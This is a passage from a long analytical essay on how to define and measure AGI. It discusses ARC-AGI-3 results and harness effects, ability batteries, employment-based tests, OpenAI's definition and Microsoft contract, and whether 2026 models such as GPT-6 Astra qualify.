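| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (the best at launch) | 0.50% | Standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not named |
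| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not named |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not named |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists GPT-6 at 99.95%. That matches its score with the adapter, so the newer scores probably come from adapters too.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses recordings from the spring to show errors the models made. GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for the arcade game Breakout. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions despite misinterpreting what clicking did. It repeated the mistake in the second level, where the real rule mattered, and never recovered.

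ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, with the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It also invented a compact notation for its notes. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation, or where the player stood and which way it faced.

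The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game before bonuses. Raising the reasoning effort often lowered the cost. The harness affected the score much more than reasoning effort did.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
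| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

### Which harness is fair?

The foundation started with so little software because it thought a purpose-built harness contains its builders' ideas about particular games. Its evidence was a harness that researchers at Duke University had built with a few public games in mind. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation argued that a future AGI wouldn't need such help with a new task.

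OpenAI objected to how the official harness handled memory. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the oldest messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

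The foundation now publishes both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness tests all companies' models under the same conditions, and the foundation still believes a future AGI should succeed with it. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory its makers designed for it.

The adapter seems the fairer of the two for judging whether a system can learn a game. Remembering one's own thoughts is not specific to any one game, and the human testers did it too. Developers can switch on the same features for any other work. A frozen model's weights don't change during a game, so whatever it learns about the rules has to be in the record that the harness keeps, and deleting the record erases that learning.

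Preserved reasoning may explain only part of the improvement. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. How the adapter handles the game's history presumably matters a good deal too.

Scores should not be compared across harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's coverage had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, when the fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in two months. The memory settings don't account for it, since Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings, even on the easier public games.

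### Learning an unknown game

The results are strong evidence that the best systems can discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game with less trial and error than most people. A player who has memorised similar puzzles still has to find out what the new game's keys do, and every wasted move lowers the score.

The test measures experience much better than priors, however. It counts a model's actions in the game but not how many similar games the model was trained on, so the score leaves out half of the denominator in Chollet's definition. The foundation itself warned that a company could train a model on large numbers of synthetic games resembling those in the test.

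In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which a model writes its theory of a game as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to search for a plan. If a prediction fails, the harness stops the plan and the model revises its theory. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with an ordinary coding harness. With the new harness, it scored 99.2% and took 57% as many actions as humans did. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models could already understand unfamiliar environments but needed the right harness to use that understanding.

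Astra also won all 21 public games in DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, when run with Schema, and 19 with a basic harness, both at maximum effort. So its ability isn't confined to coloured grids, although the text games are still short and have definite rules.

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud as they played the ARC games, and compared 144 successful human runs with 119 successful runs by models in strong harnesses. Both groups made analogies with familiar games and tested hypotheses. People explored without a hypothesis more often than models did, and more often worked from a rough idea of a rule, such as that an enemy follows you, without knowing its exact timing. Models tended to write down precise numbers.

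That precision works because ARC-AGI-3 games are small and their rules mostly show up as visible changes. Liu and colleagues suggest harder tests with delayed effects, rules that contradict common sense, and worlds too complicated to model cell by cell. Rough ideas might be an advantage in such tests.

Chollet listed the lack of evidence about what scores predict as a weakness of the original ARC, and Astra's results give a further reason for caution. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced, even though Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times the older model's on the same harness. The ability to learn new games quickly and performance on a broad range of other work evidently don't always improve together.

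### Did the goalposts move?

The designers did not expect ARC-AGI-3 to be beaten so soon. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI reasoning remained tied to the knowledge in a model's training, and that closing the efficiency gap on the earlier tests would take fundamental science and new ideas. Before the launch, ARC Prize also guessed that machines would still need more actions than people even after they could finish the games. It now concedes that this was wrong for the best models, which generally play a game about as efficiently as people do once they understand it.

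In January, Chollet and colleagues placed machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" firmly in science fiction. The ARC games have not refuted this forecast, because none of them tests for such innovation, but evidence from mathematics counts against it. By July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

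The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't claim that Astra qualifies. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals.

Critics can quote ARC Prize's own statements against it. Before the launch, ARC Prize wrote that games of this kind revealed a wide gap between people and machines, and that until the gap closed, "we do not have AGI." In the spring it released its human results, saying, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Readers could reasonably take this to mean that closing the gap would show that AGI had been achieved.

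The absence of a gap in learning ability on one test can't show that a system is AGI, even though a large gap can show that it isn't. In December 2024, well before ARC-AGI-3 existed, Chollet had already set a more demanding condition. He said AGI would be here when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Solving one benchmark doesn't meet that condition, so the standard hasn't changed on this point.

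The ARC Prize Foundation is considering tests of recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, neither of which is easy for regular people. If it adopts them because it can no longer find simple tasks that AI systems fail, the condition François Chollet set in 2024 for the arrival of AGI will have been met.

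## Matching people: batteries of abilities and paid work

François Chollet's condition for AGI compares machines with ordinary people but does not specify which human abilities matter. Psychologists have spent more than a century cataloguing those abilities, and some AI researchers now use the catalogue as a checklist for machines. Others ask how much paid work a machine could take over.

### Sorting human abilities

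The catalogue of abilities is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It relies on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, history, jigsaw puzzles and imagining how a shape looks from behind. People who do well in vocabulary usually do well in history, and those who are good at jigsaws are usually good at imagining shapes. The links between the two pairs are weaker, so a psychologist would infer two broad abilities, one for knowledge and one for visual thinking. But people who do well on one kind of test also tend to do better than average on the others. To account for this, the theory places a general factor, g, above the broad abilities.

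*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) outlines the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of a hierarchy of cognitive abilities, with general intelligence (g) at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones below those. The broad abilities include reasoning about new problems, short-term memory, and reading and writing, as well as smell, touch and speed of movement.

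Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including McGrew, turned the theory into a criterion in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They count an AI as AGI if its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least match those of a well-educated adult. They left out smell, touch and movement to measure the mind rather than its sensors or motors, and divided the rest into ten abilities worth ten points each.

Many of the tests resemble those that psychologists give to people. In one, Mary buys a can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. In another, it sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right. In a hearing test, it has to say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. There is no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for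 a company to train a model on the answers, but it also means two graders may reach different scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
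| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

### The trouble with a total

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. The storage tests use everyday tasks, such as recalling a shopping list from earlier in the day or the plot of a film from last weekend. Because the total is a sum of points, a model that was perfect at everything else would score 90% without being able to do either task. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case, call the condition a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

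Other ways of combining the scores don't let strengths make up for a zero. One can take the minimum, which is the worst of the ten scores. Or one can take the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so that a single zero makes the result zero. Here is what would happen to GPT-5's result if its storage improved and nothing else changed:

| Storage score | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
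|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 1% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |

The average is almost the same whether or not the model has a memory. The geometric mean is too sensitive to memory, rising 39 points when the model goes from no memory to almost none.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averages a range of means, from the ordinary average through the geometric mean to the stricter harmonic mean. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. These results depend on the tiny number that Fourati substitutes for every zero. Without the substitution, GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero instead of 16%, and with a number a million times smaller it would be 4%. Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but similar percentages don't show that the two scores measure the same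 thing.

Strict rules give odd results for people too. A person born deaf who communicates by signing might score zero for auditory processing, and both the minimum and the geometric mean would then put that person's general intelligence at zero.

The scores also depend heavily on how the abilities are divided. McGrew's list of 16 abilities includes long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on it, its average over nine abilities would have been 61%, and its geometric mean would have been 54% instead of zero. There is a good case for separating storage from retrieval, because people with amnesia can often recall their childhood while forming no new memories, but a measure of general intelligence shouldn't change by 54 points because of that choice.

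If a lab treats the total score as a target, the way the total is calculated can affect which abilities the lab tries to improve. The lab could raise GPT-5's average by gaining six points from vision and four from hearing, without improving memory. If the total were the minimum score instead, the lab could raise it only by improving memory, until memory reached 30%, the next lowest score. Publishing the ten scores separately avoids this choice and gives an engineer more information.

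In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott used the ten scores to sort the remaining problems by difficulty. They expected ordinary engineering to fix most of the gaps, including those in hearing, speed and vision. Some apparent reasoning failures came from poor visual perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text. Only memory storage seemed to need a breakthrough, because the models' weights didn't change after training.

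Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later wrote that newer models had increased this confidence. Everything except storage adds up to 90 points, so such a model would need more than 5 of the 10 points for storage.

Scores for those newer models are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures in November.

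### Comparing machines with actual people

Hendrycks and colleagues based full marks on a judgement about what a well-educated adult can do and didn't give their tests to a sample of adults. They say that a score of 100% means mastery of every area, which is more than a university degree implies.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) measures AI systems against actual human performance. It rates how general a system is separately from how well it performs. The five performance levels, from lowest to highest, are "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile and a virtuoso one the 99th.

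The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, explains how to collect data for the comparison with people. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

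Testers would first give the system private tasks for each faculty, in several formats and at various difficulty levels, and have an independent party check the tasks and results. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would report the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, without combining the results into an overall score. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system below the median on even one faculty would struggle with some real-world tasks.

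If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. They are related, so more people would be, but presumably still far fewer than half. A machine could therefore be more capable than most people in nearly every respect and still fail by missing the median on one faculty.

So far this is a plan with hypothetical profiles and no results. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academics to fill them.

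### Do the categories fit machines?

Factor analysis describes how people differ, not what a mind consists of. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, notes that tests designed for people don't measure the abilities all test-takers are assumed to share. A mathematics exam, for example, doesn't test whether candidates can form lasting memories, because people can be assumed to have that ability. GPT-5's combination of perfect mathematics and no lasting memory would be a rare neurological case in a person, and the exam wouldn't detect it.

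Machines seem to have something like g. In a study of 591 language models and 12 tests, discussed in *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that the models' abilities are also correlated. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examined 36 models' results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and found almost no sign of separate abilities for separate subjects. In the subjects with enough data, a model's rank closely followed its overall rank, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.92.

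The cause may be quite different from what produces g in people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that many of the models' abilities rise with the amount of computation used in training. Similarly, expensive cars tend to have better brakes, seats and stereos, but no single part is responsible for all three. A study of academic subjects also can't show whether memory, hearing and reasoning are correlated in machines, and GPT-5's scores suggest that they aren't.

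*When benchmark inferences do not compose* raises a separate problem, arguing that a score can accurately describe how a model did on a test without predicting what it will do elsewhere, and that each use of a score needs its own evidence. When researchers ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests, the order didn't match a ranking by behaviour on corresponding tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. These are attitudes, not abilities, so the finding doesn't refute the battery. But Burnell and colleagues themselves say that researchers still have to establish how the battery's ten faculties relate to real-world performance.

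### Ten abilities and no agent

A system could pass every test in the battery when asked and still be unable to run a project. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition leaves out autonomy and doesn't state whether performing on request is enough. The ability to carry a project through also counts for little in the score, since planning is worth one point in a hundred, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

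*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) organises the tests for agents around five properties: interacting with an environment, learning and adapting, autonomy, pursuing goals, and staying consistent over time. The battery covers learning fairly well through its storage tests but doesn't test whether a system can keep working towards a goal without supervision.

Small errors also add up over a long job. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time would score about 95% on a battery of one-step questions, but it would get through a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

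This may not be a fault in a definition of intelligence, since a scholar who only answers other people's questions can be highly intelligent. But an employer usually needs someone who can finish the job.

### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, argued that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay, and suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) treats this as a more demanding test than making coffee in a stranger's house or earning a university degree. In a set of lecture slides, Nilsson lists sample jobs including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The last two require a body, which the battery of abilities does not cover.

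Nilsson claims that a machine with human-level intelligence could do most jobs. But automating most jobs wouldn't necessarily require human-level intelligence, because engineers might automate a thousand jobs with a thousand separate machines, each as narrow as Deep Blue.

Nilsson saw this and argued against working towards automation that way. In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he calls for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn or be taught any of thousands of human jobs. These systems would start with minimal, though still extensive, abilities, including the ability to improve by learning.

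An educable system is a much better design target than the test itself. Counting jobs rewards a company for automating them one at a time. An educable system would be more like a school-leaver, who can't yet do any of the jobs but could train for most of them. A newborn, who has even fewer skills, also fits Nilsson's description fairly well.

### OpenAI's definition and the Microsoft clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), finds three conditions in this definition: the systems must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and be highly autonomous. The systems don't need consciousness, emotions or humanlike thinking.

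The definition omits Nilsson's condition that the system be educable. It also uses the plural "systems", so a large collection of narrow machines might qualify. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the money people earn from them. A machine that did all the best-paid desk work but couldn't clean a room might pass by one of these measures and fail by another.

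These ambiguities mattered because AGI was a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* explains that, under the original partnership, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive deal once OpenAI achieved AGI. So OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft to dispute it. According to a press report that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, the two companies considered treating AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check that figure, but profit doesn't measure how many kinds of task the AI can do.

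On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. They announced new terms two months later. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

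The software developer Simon Willison (2026) inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause was dead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why won't we call it AGI?") reports that Brockman now describes AGI as more of a spiritual concept, connected with the company's mission. The contract now uses fixed dates where it used to rely on the definition of AGI.

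### Measuring paid work

Testers have moved towards tasks that resemble paid work, partly because the older exams had become too easy for models. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis removed from its Intelligence Index three tests that the top models had largely mastered. One of the replacements measures economically useful work.

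| Test | What the system has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Carry out tasks close to real office processes | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| DAYJOB: Healthcare | Work through long clinical, insurance, pharmacy and compliance jobs | 48.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The first two scores are OpenAI's own, which AGI Society collected in September 2026. The last comes from Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, in which the system gets no exact instructions and has to work out what the job requires.

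Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, so what is hard for people is a poor guide to what is hard for a model. 吴 attributes the difference to mathematics having clear rules and checkable answers, which long office processes with vague goals often lack. The percentages are shares of the tasks or marks in each test, so a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't mean that Astra could take over 41.4% of office jobs. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and an employee has to do nearly all of them.

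Employers also need reliability. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 could work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Many jobs require more than 80%. In a less controlled test, an AI ran a small shop in San Francisco. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily, and lost $62,000 in four months. Many new shops with human managers also lose money, so this is only an anecdote, but an ordinary manager would be expected to avoid these mistakes.

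### Valuable without being general

Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a measure of AGI because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. Davis adds that new technology often changes how a job is done instead of doing what the worker did. A dishwasher does a job that restaurants used to pay people for, but it can't see a plate or pick one up. Comparing its abilities with a person's would have been a poor way to predict its usefulness.

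Employment figures are even less direct evidence of what machines can do. According to Huxiu, the European Central Bank found that companies using AI heavily were more likely to hire. Yet employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. AI with the same abilities could be behind both results, since hiring also depends on demand, wages and what managers believe about AI.

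The standard of "most economically valuable work" can also change without anyone deciding to change it. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations. Machines made calculation so cheap that hardly anyone would now list arithmetic among the economy's valuable jobs. If this keeps happening, the phrase will tend to mean whatever work machines still do badly, and a system could keep improving without ever being able to do most of it.

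An evaluator could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs as of a certain date. To test generality as well as usefulness, the evaluator would also have to choose jobs that the system's developers hadn't prepared it for, and record how much teaching it needed to do each one. Such a test would come much closer to what Nilsson wanted than any current score does.

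## Whether the models of 2026 meet the criteria

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Four days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that AGI had arrived.

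Neither of them named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society soon pointed out. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting what people would agree to call AGI, and he gave no criteria for checking it. Huang's statement is even weaker evidence. Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026), and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had already declared AGI's arrival earlier in the year, citing the popularity of AI agents. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant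 marketing term".

The claim that AGI has arrived is easy to accept if the criteria are weak enough. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes a first stage of AGI in which a system acts effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. The people who popularised the term "AGI" would have called such a system narrow.

The AGI Society made a more careful assessment, comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These included Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, and ten tasks chosen by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to originate something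 its designers can't explain from its design. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

Astra has some results on at least two of Marcus and Brundage's tasks, which are learning to play an unfamiliar video game within hours and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Others on their list, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, need human judges and a lot of time.

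The society also warned against crediting Astra with everything OpenAI's systems can do. Within days of the release, OpenAI disclosed a proof addressing the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it. A company's systems could therefore cover a very broad set of abilities together without any one of them being general.

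Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If he is right, Astra fails Chollet's condition that no such tasks remain, though it could still meet several of the other criteria.

### How training produced breadth

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. The first two account for most of its breadth.

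In pre-training, the model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). If it gave the actual next word a probability of 1/4, its penalty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a probability of 1/2. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to lower the average penalty across an enormous amount of text.

A language model can learn to translate French without being told to, because some of its training text consists of French sentences followed by their English versions, and a model that can translate predicts the English words better. Similarly, being able to multiply helps it predict what follows "17 × 6 =", and learning the rules of chess helps it predict the record of a game. A page that has named five countries, each with its capital, will probably continue in the same way, so a model also predicts better if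 it can pick up a pattern from the words just before. This is probably why models can take up a new task from a few examples without any change to their weights.

Reinforcement learning then makes the model better at completing tasks. Suppose it attempts a mathematics problem eight times and succeeds twice. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. In one common method, each success counts as 0.75 above average and each failure as 0.25 below, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. The developers need a way to check the answer, but they don't have to know how to reach it.

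Companies have to choose the problems a model trains on, even though they don't program its solutions task by task. The breadth that comes from reinforcement learning therefore depends on how many kinds of task a company can collect and score, and on how far the resulting skill carries over to other tasks.

### The argument that general AI is already here

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) argued, three years before Astra, that ChatGPT and its rivals already were artificial general intelligence. It listed five ways in which these models were general: the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of input they took, the languages they used, and their ability to follow new instructions.

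The last of these matters most to the argument, because enough training data might explain the other four. If you tell a model that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters and ask for an example, it can answer "give" and "take" even if the word was new to it. Its range then extends beyond the tasks in its training data to any task that somebody can describe. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to information tasks that people can do, pose in ordinary language and score. They admitted that the models invented citations and got simple sums wrong, and compared them with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable but still the first general-purpose electronic computer.

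Agüera y Arcas has since offered a reason why training on words should produce such broad abilities. He told Musser that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that any system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People differ in this respect, since some patients who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. In his later book, according to an interview published by the Poggio Lab, he argues that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of. In a *Nature* commentary described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks use a different argument to reach the same conclusion about current models, that by reasonable standards and with fair comparisons, generally intelligent machines exist.

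*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) answered the original essay within days and placed it in a long line of breathless predictions. Marcus has long held that language models don't know what they are saying and that robust AI needs mechanisms for manipulating symbols.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already tried to answer such objections by dividing them into two kinds. They see no reason to accept the first, which is that a system must be built a certain way to count as AGI, whatever it can do. The second is a prediction that a system not built that way will fail, and a good test will show whether that is true.

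Marcus's view has fared badly as a prediction. Astra invented its own symbolic notation while playing ARC's unfamiliar games, and it has formalised a very difficult proof. Marcus could fairly reply that Astra does much of this by writing symbols down and running code on an ordinary computer, so it does have machinery for symbols. But nobody had to design the connection between the symbols and the rest of the system.

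The division into two kinds of objection omits a third, that intelligence concerns how a system acquires its abilities. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers behind the 2012 roadmap, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. This is close to Chollet's measure, which divides skill by prior knowledge and experience. It is a good objection about efficiency, but how much a system has read is weak evidence of how many things it can do. Bach's machine would also be well above human level, which most definitions of AGI don't require.

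Goertzel, who uses Astra, objects that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point may not count against Astra, because a machine that could do whatever Goertzel can do would pass most tests of human-level intelligence. Fried reports that Astra helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, which is some evidence of creativity, and the proof by its stronger sibling model is better evidence. Goertzel may mean the kind of creativity that opens a new field, for which nobody has a test.

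### Twelve requirements, one by one

Laird and Wray's list gives a more detailed answer than yes or no. They wrote it for whole architectures, so an assessment should cover a model together with its harness.

| Requirement | Do current systems meet it? | What supplies the ability |
|---|---|---|
| R0 New tasks without reprogramming | Yes | Model |
| R1 Symbol system | Yes, on the looser reading | Model |
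| R2 Knowledge tied to a sense | Partly | Model |
| R3 Large bodies of knowledge | Yes | Model |
| R4 Different levels of generality | Probably | Model |
| R5 Diverse levels of knowledge | Probably | Model |
| R6 Beliefs independent of perception | Yes, with help | Model and harness |
| R7 Hierarchical control knowledge | Yes, on fairly short tasks | Model and harness |
| R8 Knowledge about its own thinking | Disputed | Model |
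| R9 Brief to unlimited deliberation | Partly | Model and harness |
| R10 Diverse, comprehensive learning | Disputed | Model, harness and developers |
| R11 Incremental, online learning | Only through records | Harness |

**R0** is the clearest success. Astra played games it had never seen, without instructions. It also operates software by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Brockman told Stratechery that for the previous two years developers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted a model to use, and that many programs had no interface to connect to. He also said that some of the instructions OpenAI's staff had carefully written for earlier models make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods by itself.

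Astra meets **R1** on the looser reading, which doesn't require designers to build in the symbols, because it can combine symbols by rules it has just made up.

**R2** requires knowledge in the form a particular sense provides. Models work with images and sound, and the AGI Society lists a score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, which is hard to do without reading a screen. But Laird and Wray had robots in mind as well as office software, and a text-and-image model has no sense of touch or limb position.

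The evidence for **R3** is strong. Astra, using tools, scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, and no single expert knows enough to attempt more than a fraction of the questions.

**R4** requires an agent to hold both particular facts, such as that this door sticks, and general rules, such as that doors swing on hinges. Astra recorded both kinds in its notes on the ARC games, which is a small example of what R4 requires. **R5** is best read as the ability to use whatever knowledge is available, whether a great deal or almost none. Astra's results in professional examinations, which draw on a great deal of knowledge, and in wordless games, which provide almost none, suggest that it has this ability. However, neither R4 nor R5 has its own test.

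A model can meet **R6** as long as what it has inferred about things it can't observe stays in its context. The harness controls what stays there, which helps to explain why Astra's ARC scores depended so much on the harness.

For **R7**, the best evidence comes from a set-up called PRO-LONG, in which ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs while it played. In a maze game with guards, Astra built a hierarchy of programs that nobody had supplied. It first wrote one for finding its way, then added one with rules for combat, another that modelled the moving patrols, and a small tool for checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize cautions that the results belong to the model and its tools combined, since the human testers could not run code.

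The checking tool is also relevant to **R8**, because a player that tests its own predictions must in some sense know that they could be wrong. But knowing this is far from having an accurate picture of one's own thinking. Burnell and colleagues found that good tests of metacognition, among other tests, were missing, so the entry for R8 is a question mark.

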